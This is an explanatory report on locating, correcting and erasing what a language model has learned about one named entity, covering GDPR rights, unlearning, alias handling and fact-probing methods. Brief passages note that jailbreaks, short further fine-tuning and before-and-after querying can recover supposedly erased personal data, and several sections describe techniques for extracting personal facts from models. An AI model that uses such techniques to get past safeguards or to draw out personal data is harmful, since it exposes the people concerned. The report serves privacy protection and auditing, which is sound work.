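# Locating and Changing Everything a Language Model Has Learned About One Named Entity

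## The task and the parts of a language model it involves

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. During training it learns facts about people and organisations, many of which it can reproduce when a user asks. No list of these facts exists. The task is to find what a model has learned about one entity (a particular person or organisation), correct or erase it, and estimate how much the search missed. The work draws on research into how models recall facts, editing and erasure methods, data protection law, and the statistics of matching records to people.

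ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, generated a false story that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to prison. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the story included the man's full name and details that resembled his real life. The privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, and Ireland's authority now has the case. A person in that position might ask the provider to find everything the model has learned about them, correct what is wrong and erase the rest.

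"Everything" could mean every mention of the person in the training data, every fact about them that the model can be made to state, or the numbers inside the model that produce those statements. A provider needs different tools to search for each, and completing one search does not complete the others.

### How a model produces a statement about a person

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that handles text as tokens. A token is a chunk of text, usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the example of the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A typical tokenizer cuts it into eight tokens, and the name takes up four of them ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller"), so no single token represents Mia Müller.

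The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) both add to the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "ller" can come to represent the whole name and not just a common ending. The MLP then works on each position separately, using thousands of neurons. If *x* is a neuron's input vector, the neuron computes *a* = *f*(*k* · *x*), where *k* is its list of input weights and *f* is a simple activation function. It then adds *a* times *v* to the residual stream, where *v* is its list of output weights. When *x* matches *k* well, *a* is large and the neuron pushes the stream strongly in the direction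 *v*. A direction is a particular mix of the numbers in the vector. Many recent models give each neuron a second list of input weights that acts as a gate, but the principle is the same.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model generates a sentence about Mia Müller's birthplace this way, one token at a time.

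Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one prompt to the next. They are *k* and *v* for every neuron, and the corresponding numbers in attention and in the token vectors. Llama 3, an open model that HmbBfDI cites, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Activations, such as *a* and *x*, are the numbers that the model computes anew for each prompt. Changing activations affects only the current run, unlike changing the weights, which affects every later conversation.

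### Why one search does not stand in for another

A provider that still has its training data can search it for a name. However, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, notes in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that scraped datasets can be too large for easy keyword searches and that people may have to supply extra details to distinguish themselves from others with the same name.

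The hits also do not show what the model learned from them. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) survey how the rights to correction and erasure apply to machine learning in *Models in the dark*, and insist that any assessment start from the model itself. A model has limited capacity and training involves chance, so some of the data leaves no usable trace. The model can also generate information that the data never contained, either by inferring it or by making it up. A search of the training texts for the Norwegian man's name would presumably not turn up the murders.

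Questioning the model finds such statements, but only those that someone thinks to ask about. It also leaves their origin uncertain. A chatbot is a system built around a model, and the CNIL warns that the answer may have come from a web search or an attached document store. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model retained anything about this person, since the model may have predicted it from general patterns, for instance a nationality from a surname.

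Finding the weights behind a statement is even harder. Training consists of many small adjustments, so the contribution of any one text is spread thinly over the parameters, and methods for tracing it are still being researched. Nobody can work in the other direction either, by simply reading the facts off the weights. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by staff of Germany's federal data protection authority, describes the personal content as abstract and impossible to inspect inside the model.

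Removing information about a person is much easier in a search engine than in a language model. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, points out that a search engine keeps an index from terms to documents, so the operator can remove the link between a name and a web address. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove particular addresses from its results. A language model has no addresses to remove, and the person requesting removal cannot point to the item they object to.

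### Triples, the target set and the forget set

Researchers usually list what a model has learned as triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Staufer defines personal data in a model as any such association that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it by running the model. His dataset covers 243 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, including occupation, spouse, blood type and "convicted of". Triples suit facts like these better than anecdotes or general impressions of someone's character, which a list made only of triples will tend to miss.

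The target set is everything the model holds about the entity, and it cannot be observed directly. The forget set is the list of facts or texts given to an editing or erasure method. Knowledge coverage is the share of the target set that the forget set captures. For example, if a model holds 40 facts about a person and an investigator lists 30, of which the model holds 25, coverage is 25 out of 40. Even if the erasure works perfectly on every listed item, 15 facts survive, and for five of the items there is nothing to erase. In practice the investigator knows only the 30 listed items, so coverage has to be estimated statistically.

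Research on unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, mostly starts from texts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and sets out the standard framework, which divides the training data into a part to remove and a part to retain. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had been trained only on the retained part. To remove a whole entity, researchers usually collect or generate samples about it and treat them as the part to remove. This turns an open-ended request into a fixed list of samples, and the quality of the result depends on that list. Staufer objects that unlearning methods assume someone already has such a list.

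The framework also fits the Norwegian complaint poorly. If no training text contains the accusation, there is no text to remove. A model retrained without any mention of the man could still make up a different false claim when asked about him.

### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

A provider can suppress answers about a person without changing the model's weights, most simply with a filter that blocks or rewrites outputs containing the person's name. Graßhoff and colleagues note that researchers have documented ways around such measures. Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the model, so no wording of a question can recover it.

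Changing the weights does not always guarantee removal either. Exact methods, the simplest of which is full retraining on cleaned data, formally guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the removed data. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights and take far less compute. Graßhoff and colleagues say these methods suppress the data's influence without removing it. They may leave residual effects that no standard procedure can check for. Staufer adds that attackers can often recover sensitive information through brief further training or through jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A model's refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed.

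Models tend to perform worse after unlearning than after retraining, and the damage can grow steeply as more data is erased. Erasure can also expose the data it was meant to hide, because someone who can query the model before and after may use the difference to reconstruct that data. For filters, the CNIL recommends general rules against outputting personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have objected, partly because the blacklist can help an outsider work out who is on it.

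Model editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new, known answer to a chosen question. Qiu and colleagues identify this as the main difference from unlearning, which doesn't require a replacement answer. Correcting a person's birthplace is therefore an editing task, while deleting it is an unlearning task that leaves open what the model should answer afterwards.

### Who makes such requests

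The clearest legal basis is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation processes about them, Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases. The organisation has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. Only individuals have these rights, so a company that finds false claims about itself in a chatbot's answers faces the same technical problem but has to rely on other law or on the provider's willingness to help.

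The right to erasure is not absolute. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm of disclosure against the cost to the provider. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large model that correctly describes their public functions, and the provider may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. But the provider must in principle offer a solution when a model that helps insurers reveals details of how someone's claim was settled. Harmful falsehoods, such as wrongly saying that someone committed a crime, also count in favour of the person asking. Graßhoff and colleagues cite legal scholars who hold that Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining despite the cost, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee.

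Auditing needs the same search. A regulator may want to check a provider's claim that its model holds no personal data, and a provider answering an access request has to report what its investigation found, with sample outputs. Existing privacy audits help only in part. Many plant random test strings in the training data and later check whether they leak, which requires control of the training process. Graßhoff and colleagues observe that a measure of a model's overall tendency to leak may be a poor guide to what it leaks about one individual. They add that other developers adapt and redistribute models, so a fact that one provider has corrected may remain in derived models that neither the provider nor the person knows about.

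### Whether weights contain personal data

The right to erasure applies to a model only if the model contains personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether it does. Under the GDPR, personal data is information relating to a living person who is identified or could be identified. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in 2024 that language models store none, only tokens and learned relationships between them. It argued that the fragment "ller" carries no information about anyone, and that its frequent appearance after "Mü" reflects the German language rather than facts about a particular Mia Müller. It contrasted tokens with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data because they identify a particular person or object. On this view, a person can demand access, correction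 or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, took a different view in December 2024. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the relation. Authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, but a model designed to give out personal data about people in its training data is not. To accept that a model is anonymous, authorities need evidence that nobody can extract such data by reasonable means and that the model's outputs do not relate to those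 people.

HmbBfDI's argument from tokens seems the weaker part of its case. Any computer file stores a name as units that mean nothing alone, yet a customer record is still personal data. Spelling patterns may explain why "ller" follows "Mü", but they do not explain how a model can give a particular person's birthplace correctly in response to many different wordings of the question. The paper's argument about evidence is stronger. A plausible output may match the truth by chance, and confirming that it came from training data usually requires access to that data, which few outsiders have. HmbBfDI also argues that deliberate extraction attacks take disproportionate effort and may be unlawful. The EDPB replies in effect that attacks are not always necessary, since users can obtain personal data by accident in ordinary use.

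Later guidance has mostly followed the Board. The CNIL stated in January 2026 that large language models fed by public sources generally cannot count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, add that whether data is anonymous can depend on who holds it and what means of identification they are reasonably likely to use. On that approach, the same weights might be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. *Language models with and without personal data*, a 2024 blog post by the law firm VISCHER, had proposed something similar. It treated the prompt as the means of identification, to be assessed by how likely its use is in each application.

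The courts have not settled the question. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's authority had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice concerns press publishers' rights, not data protection. In November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to treat the questions about training as inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). In Britain, a judge found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion contain no reproductions of protected works, according to DWF's *Tech Data Insights* (2025). That ruling concerned copyright, and weights that hold no copy of a text could still yield a fact about the person the text describes.

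The two positions differ less in practice than in law. If HmbBfDI is right, a reliable output filter can satisfy a request. The CNIL treats retraining as the most effective remedy but accepts robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate. It also concedes that providers generally cannot find all the data a model has memorised about a person unless that person supplies more information, such as the prompts that reveal it. The CNIL ties this concession to the current state of the art, so providers may have to grant requests they can now refuse if techniques for identification and unlearning improve.

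## Define the entity: its names, its namesakes and references without a name

A person who asks a provider what its model has learned about them usually starts by giving a name. Other people may share that name, and texts may refer to the person by a different name or by none. Before searching, an investigator should therefore write a reference record, a short document that identifies the entity, lists the names and descriptions that may refer to it, and explains how to tell it apart from its namesakes. The investigator will need this record at every later stage, for example to word questions to the model and to decide which search results are about the entity.

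### What goes into the reference record

Organisations need a record as much as people do. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, use the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. Writers also call it "the Bills", "Buffalo" or simply "the team", and Buffalo is also a city in New York State. A record for the team could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Note |
|---|---|---|
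| Identifier | Q221626 in Wikidata | Stays the same if the name changes |
| Canonical name | Buffalo Bills | Heads the record, but is not always the best search term |
| Aliases | the Bills; Buffalo | "Buffalo" needs support from the surrounding text |
| Other scripts | Баффало Биллс (Russian) | List each spelling separately |
| Role | Professional team in the National Football League | For a person, add dates to each job |
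| Descriptions | "the team"; "Josh Allen's team" | "The team" counts only where the text has already named the Bills; Allen joined in 2018 |
| Namesake | Buffalo, New York (Q40435) | Texts about the city mention hospitals and companies, not playoffs |

The choice of canonical name is partly a matter of convention. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) notes that Wikidata's Russian entries put the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich". This sounds bureaucratic in Russian, and "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi" is more neutral. An exact-match search for one form would miss the other. An identifier such as a Wikidata number avoids the problem, but most private individuals don't have one, so the investigator has to assign one for the case.

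Roles and descriptions need dates because "the chief executive" of a company can be a different person in different years. Several kinds of detail, such as a birth year, a relative and an employer, also help identify the entity, since a text may mention only one of them.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) provide a useful checklist of alias types in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They collected names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their categories include birth names, former and married names, short names, surnames alone, initialisms, pseudonyms, misspellings, and spellings with or without accents. Anyone who copies aliases from redirects should check them by hand, since some book titles redirect to the author.

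### The same question under different names

Aliases matter because a model may answer a question about an entity correctly under one name and incorrectly under another. In a pilot test, Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, questions once with the canonical name and once with an alias. In 23.7% of 14,489 comparisons, only one of the two answers was correct. The correct answer came from the canonical name in 2,821 comparisons and from the alias in 608. In their main dataset, the same model answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. Some alias-only successes may be lucky guesses, but an investigator who asked only under the canonical name would miss the facts behind the rest.

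The main experiment covered 13 models and 14,672 triples. Small spelling changes, such as a missing accent or full stop, made the least difference. Aliases and abbreviations made more difference, and initialisms were especially unreliable. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was fully consistent. The questions were all in English and the models are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates may not apply to other languages or newer models.

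However, what a model learns about an entity under one name seems to be partly available under its other names. The researchers counted how often the training data mentioned each entity under any name, and how often under the particular name in the question. For canonical names, the total count predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the count of that one name, but the count of that name did not predict accuracy after they controlled for the total. For aliases, both counts usually helped predict accuracy. These results fit with later evidence of neurons that respond to several names for one entity.

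Asking a model which names belong together is a poor way to build the list, at least with an older model. When asked whether two names referred to the same entity, Pythia-12B scored 52% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

### Partial matches and namesakes

A partial match fits part of an entity's name or description but leaves the identity uncertain. In an article about Josh Allen, the Bills' quarterback, "Allen" almost certainly refers to him, but in a list of players from several teams it may not. The initials "J. A." fit far more people. A company's old name refers to that company in texts from before the name change, but may refer to a different company in later texts if the name was sold along with a division. The investigator has to read the surrounding text to settle such cases.

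Even a complete match may be wrong, because namesakes can share the whole name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. When a model is asked for a biography of someone with such a name, it may combine true facts about different people into one that is true of none of them. An investigator who gathers facts by requesting biographies can therefore collect a namesake's facts by mistake.

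Distinguishing details greatly help a model tell namesakes apart. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five language models whether pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. In five of the pairs, two different people had exactly the same name, such as Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 decisions right, counting a refusal to decide as a failure. When the researchers added details from the source behind each name, such as dates, family ties and offices held, the models got 24 right and declined to decide on the other one. The test was very small, and the researchers had picked cases with good evidence for both names. A real search will often turn up a name with no such details nearby.

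A name can also mislead a model that already has enough evidence. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the test, judged 94% of 108 pairs correctly from the details alone and 88% when it also saw the names. The drop could be due to chance, but in all 13 of its errors with names, the model mistook two different people for one, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly without the names. An investigator who uses a small model to sort results could run the comparison with and without the names and read the cases where the answers differ.

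Software is also unreliable at matching names across scripts. Chen and Zhang took 316 pairs of names, half of which referred to the same person, converted every name to plain Latin letters and compared the spellings. This gave the right answer for 60% of the pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The record should therefore list known transliterations.

### Finding an entity in training data

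The record also helps a provider search its training data. Gottesman and colleagues studied this kind of search by labelling the entities mentioned throughout English Wikipedia and training 12 small language models on it. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million passages, with 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

Wikipedia's hyperlinks are the most reliable labels because human editors add them. A link to the team's article gets a score of 1 for the team. Editors usually link only the first mention in an article, so the researchers used entity linking to find more mentions. In entity linking, a program compares the words around a name with short descriptions of possible entities, picks the closest match and gives a confidence score.

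For expressions such as "the team" and "their", they used coreference resolution, which groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. The hyperlinks and linked names in a group indicate which entity it refers to. If these links point to more than one entity, the method adds up the support *S*(*e*) for each entity *e* and gives that entity the score exp *S*(*e*) / Σ exp *S*(*e*′), where the sum runs over all the candidates. For example, if the team has support of 3 and the city has support of 1, the team scores 0.88.

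The Wikipedia article on Josh Allen shows how the methods work together. Coreference resolution assigns the "Buffalo" in "his Buffalo tenure" to the team with a score of 1.0. In a later passage about Allen's work outside football, entity linking assigns "Buffalo" to the city with a score of 0.98. The researchers labelled whole articles before cutting them into passages, so a passage that says only "Allen" can still get the right label.

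They then tested retrieval for 1,000 entities, from rarely to very frequently mentioned. They compared their labels with string matching, which looks for the exact letters of a name. They searched for the canonical name alone and then with the aliases listed in Wikidata added, running each search in case-sensitive and case-insensitive versions. For each entity and method, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, judged up to 100 of the retrieved passages. The labels produced more correct passages than string matching for roughly 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the version of string matching.

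Precision is the share of retrieved passages that really mention the entity. As the number of retrieved passages grew, precision stayed at 97% or higher for the labels. It fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search for the canonical name, and to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included aliases.

Adding aliases to string search made the results worse overall. Aliases should improve recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds, but the researchers conclude that the extra noise outweighed any gain. The city of Buffalo's aliases, for example, include "City of Light", which is also a nickname for Paris. But aliases may not account for the whole gap between 84% and 27%, because the two searches also treated capitals differently. A search for "the Bills" that ignores capitals will also find passages about people paying the bills.

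In the test, when a method retrieved more than 100 passages for an entity, the judge saw only a sample of 100, so the comparison shows how precise the results were but not how many mentions the method missed. Links made with high confidence can also be wrong. In a manual check of 112 mentions, the researchers found three errors, including one that linked an outlaw named George Kilroy to a science fiction story with a confidence of 0.91.

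Applying the method to a large model's training data would also take a lot of computation. Labelling Wikipedia took eight high-end processors five days, and modern training sets are often thousands of times larger. Most web pages lack links to a knowledge base, although entity linking on its own still worked reasonably well.

### References without a name

The retrieval test provides little evidence of how well the labels handle implicit mentions, such as "he" or "the team". Leaving out coreference resolution barely changed the results, but the judge was given only about 130 characters around each mention and told to look for the entity's name or a standard part of it. It was therefore unlikely to approve a passage that referred to Donald Trump only through "his Mexico City Policy".

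In a separate analysis, Gottesman and colleagues examined whether such mentions help a model learn. They took passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a factual question, and counted how often both appeared explicitly, for example as "Donald Trump" rather than "he" or "the 47th president". They then compared the questions their largest model answered correctly with those it got wrong.

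Among facts that appeared in 10 to 1,000 passages, those answered correctly had a slightly higher share of explicit mentions than those answered incorrectly. The gap was wider for facts that appeared more often, and there was none for the rarest. This evidence is correlational. Explicit names may help a model learn the fact, or passages that name both entities may state it more directly. Only an experiment that replaces pronouns with names in the training text could separate the two explanations.

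Implicit mentions also call for caution because their labels draw on the whole article, while a model trains on one passage at a time. If a passage uses only the name "Allen", it may not contain enough information to identify which Allen it is about.

Descriptions still belong in the record. A user can ask about "the quarterback the Bills drafted in 2018," and if the erasure works only for the name, the model could still answer.

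### Whether models recognise unusual names

An investigator who wants a language model to sort thousands of search results needs it to recognise the name as a name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* with more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else. The surname Adomite resembles the mineral adamite, and the Brazilian name Albanir resembles Albania. They placed each name in two-sentence texts that would make sense for either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to pick out personal information.

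GPT-5 found 97% of popular American first names, but only 72% of the ambiguous names and 12% of those that resemble minerals. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the ambiguous names. Many models also recognised a name in one text but missed it in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was inconsistent for at least 10% of the names in every ambiguous category.

The test is deliberately difficult. Volunteers recognised only 66% of a selection of names that models often misread. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer generations have generally missed fewer names. The test measures only whether a model can tell a person from a thing, so it doesn't show how well a model separates two people with the same name.

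Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 78% to 95% after Pham and colleagues warned it in the prompt that unusual words could be names and added an example much like the test. They consider this somewhat impractical for general privacy tools, where the troublesome names are not known in advance. Someone searching for one particular person already knows the name and can give it to the model along with the rest of the reference record.

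### How many aliases to admit and how to treat common names

The right number of aliases depends on the task. When an investigator questions the model, each extra alias adds only a few questions, so the list can be long. It should include initialisms and other abbreviations, which change the model's answers most.

Text search needs more care because a broad alias can return mostly wrong passages. Suppose a full name returns 400 passages, of which 380 concern the entity. Adding the surname alone brings in another 5,000, of which 300 are correct. The search now finds 680 correct passages instead of 380, but precision drops from 95% to 13%. The wider search may be worthwhile if someone can sort the results, but it is useless if they go straight into a forget set. The investigator can estimate these figures for each alias by reading a sample of the passages it returns.

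A workable rule is to accept distinctive aliases on their own, and ambiguous ones only when a detail from the record, such as an employer or home town, appears nearby. This rule will miss ambiguous aliases in texts that give no such detail. A finer method, from record linkage, assigns a numerical weight to each kind of agreement between the text and the record.

The investigator can search with a long list of aliases, since a missed match leaves a fact about the entity in the model. Adding an item to the forget set should require stronger evidence that it refers to the entity, because a false match may lead the provider to erase or alter a fact about somebody else.

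When a name is very common, the record cannot list every namesake, so it should list the prominent ones and allow for an unknown person with the same name. Otherwise the investigator may assign an item to the entity because it fits none of the listed namesakes. Requiring the item to match the entity on two independent details, such as a birth year and an employer, lowers that risk.

When several people share a name, questions to the model need a distinguishing detail, since the name alone is likely to bring up its best-known bearer. But the detail can give away part of the answer, as "the Oslo dentist" does when the question is about nationality. It is safer to use a detail unrelated to the fact being tested, and to repeat the question with an invented name to see what the model answers from the detail alone.

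Some items will remain uncertain. The investigator should mark them as undecided and leave them out of the forget set, but save them, because the person may later supply a date or a former address that shows whether they refer to that person.

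## List the facts the model associates with the entity

Once the reference record is ready, the investigator can start identifying the facts the model associates with the entity. It helps to begin with a single fact, because methods for listing all the facts repeat nearly the same test for each one.

### Testing one fact

Suppose the record says that Mia Müller was born in Kiel. Asking the model for her birthplace may not show whether it associates her with Kiel. A right answer might be a lucky guess, and a model that does make the association might still answer "Berlin" because it is a more common birthplace.

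Staufer compares probabilities instead. His dataset, WikiMem, provides more than 5,000 sentence templates for its 243 relations, and his score measures how much a person's name raises the probability of the true value. The calculation starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a sentence such as "Mia Müller was born in Kiel":

NLL = −Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

A lower NLL means that the model finds the sentence more probable. The score for a person *h* and a candidate value *v* is

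*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − *α* · mean[NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*′, *v*)]

Here *h*₀ is a generic subject, "This person", and *h*′ is a name that looks similar to the entity's, such as "Enaj Doe" or "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. The mean is taken over all such names, and Staufer sets the weight *α* to 1.

The first bracket measures how much more probable the value becomes when the person's name replaces "This person", which corrects for values that are likely for anyone. The second bracket measures the same gain for the similar names. Subtracting it corrects for what the model infers from the look of a name, for instance that someone called Müller was probably born in Germany.

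Staufer then ranks the true value against 100 counterfactuals, which are values of the same kind taken from other people. He counts the fact as memorised if the true value comes first. The table shows the calculation with invented numbers and only two counterfactuals, and leaves out the tokens of the name because they add the same amount for every city.

| Birthplace | NLL for "This person" | Average NLL for similar names | NLL for Mia Müller | First bracket | Second bracket | Score |
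|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel (true) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Berlin | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Munich | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Kiel ranks first, so the fact counts as memorised. But the model gives Berlin a probability of about 8% after her name and Kiel less than 1%, so an ordinary user would rarely see the right answer. A high rank is evidence that the model associates the person with the value, but the investigator needs a separate test of whether the model would produce it in ordinary use.

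When *α* is 1, the generic-person term cancels out of the formula, and the score is the average NLL for similar names minus the NLL for the person (for Kiel, 6.6 − 5.0 = 1.6). All of the correction then comes from the similar names, but a scrambled name like "Enaj" may carry few of the cultural hints that the correction is meant to remove. Real names of the same origin might make a better control.

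### How many phrasings must succeed

Staufer tested 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people from Wikidata on five relations: occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender. He put each fact to the models in 11 phrasings. With Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of phrasings for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. But if one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for the well-known people rises above 80% for every relation. (His paper also describes the lower figures as requiring all 11 phrasings to succeed, which would be a much harder test than an average.)

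Staufer suggests that the lenient rule may suit erasure requests, because the GDPR covers what someone could retrieve by reasonably likely means. However, the rule also accepts more facts that rank first by chance. A true value has about a 1 in 101 chance of doing so in one attempt, and about a 10% chance in at least one of 11 independent attempts. The phrasings overlap, so the attempts aren't fully independent and the true figure is probably lower. A fact that ranks first in only one phrasing can be listed as a candidate, but the investigator should look for further support before adding it to the forget set.

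Success rates fell in every model when Staufer put up to four other true facts about the person before the test sentence, although this technique had improved extraction in earlier work. An investigator who needs a distinguishing detail to rule out another person with the same name should therefore run the test both with and without that detail.

### Asking for the entity as the answer

The questions so far have given the name and asked for the fact. A model that answers these correctly may fail when given the fact and asked for the name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the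 name, the order used in these sentences, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Facts taught with the name first did not reverse either, since the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one when given the description.

The researchers saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data.

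A language model learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so a sentence that puts A before B mainly teaches it to predict B from A. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation of reversal failures. In its controlled experiments, the failures came from word order, not from difficulty with inverse relations, and training on both orders largely removed them. Facts about a famous person probably occur in both orders somewhere on the web, but facts about a private individual may occur in only one.

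The problem is smaller in recent models but hasn't disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether it held a fact, each model was given the original text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked to continue it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to reliably recall 25–33% of the facts across two direct and two reverse questions.

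Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where the models did equally well on both. Letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts it held but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on reverse questions and obscure facts. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the results suggest adding multiple-choice questions and questions with reasoning switched on to any search. A correct answer to either may be an inference or a guess, so it is weaker evidence that the model holds the fact. If the investigator has a web page that the model probably trained on, the continuation test is also worth running.

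Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. However, a model that succeeds in both directions may still store the fact separately for each. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found internal patterns consistent with separate storage in models trained with such remedies.

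If a model stores the link from a name to a fact separately from the link back, a forget set that covers only one direction would leave the other intact. An erasure experiment offers some evidence for this. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to stop completing triples that began with a person's name. On attributes of the person that the model had known at the start, its accuracy fell from 100% to 24%. But when the researchers blanked out the name in the person's Wikipedia article, the model still filled it in correctly 80% of the time.

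Reverse questions need careful wording. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always produce a valid inverse. For example, "Mia Müller works at the university hospital" cannot be tested in reverse by asking "Who works at the university hospital?", because that question has thousands of right answers. The investigator can add details to the question until only one person fits, or use a ranking test. WikiMem includes counterfactual names as well as counterfactual values, so the same approach could rank the entity's name against 100 others for a fixed fact.

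### Ways to draw out more facts

Researchers have the model produce the list itself to find facts that nobody has thought to test. They mostly evaluate the results on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. They fine-tune a model on these pairs. Since the authors exist nowhere else, the 20 pairs for each author can serve as the target set.

The most direct method is to ask the model for everything at once, a step that *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls confession. Its method, CONFS, gives the model only a name and tells it to recall everything it can, including less common details. CONFS repeats the prompt five times because the answers vary, then uses a second model, GPT-4o, to break the answers into triples.

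*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has the model write questions about the entity and then answer each one separately. It keeps only questions that contain the entity's name and do not repeat earlier ones.

Both methods let the model choose the topics. Yamashita and colleagues also began with an open request for triples, then tried a version that supplies the relation. For example, the program gives the model ("Harry Potter", "defeat", –), and the model fills in the missing object. The program then moves on to the next relation on a fixed list.

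An answer can also lead to further questions. If a model names a book by the entity, CONFS may ask when the book came out, and stops if the model answers "UNKNOWN". Kim and colleagues call these follow-up questions reconfession. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, extend the idea to a memory graph, a network of items that the model mentions in connection with the entity. Their method, MAGE, works as follows:

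1. It asks the model about the entity ten times and extracts the people, works, places and events from each response.
2. It scores each item by the share of responses that mention it, and keeps items that reach 0.2 for real people or 0.3 for TOFU authors.
3. It asks about the entity again together with each item it has kept, and repeats the process up to two or three steps away from the entity.
4. It weights each link by how often the second item came up in questions about the first, and follows the heavier links more often when it writes questions for the forget set.

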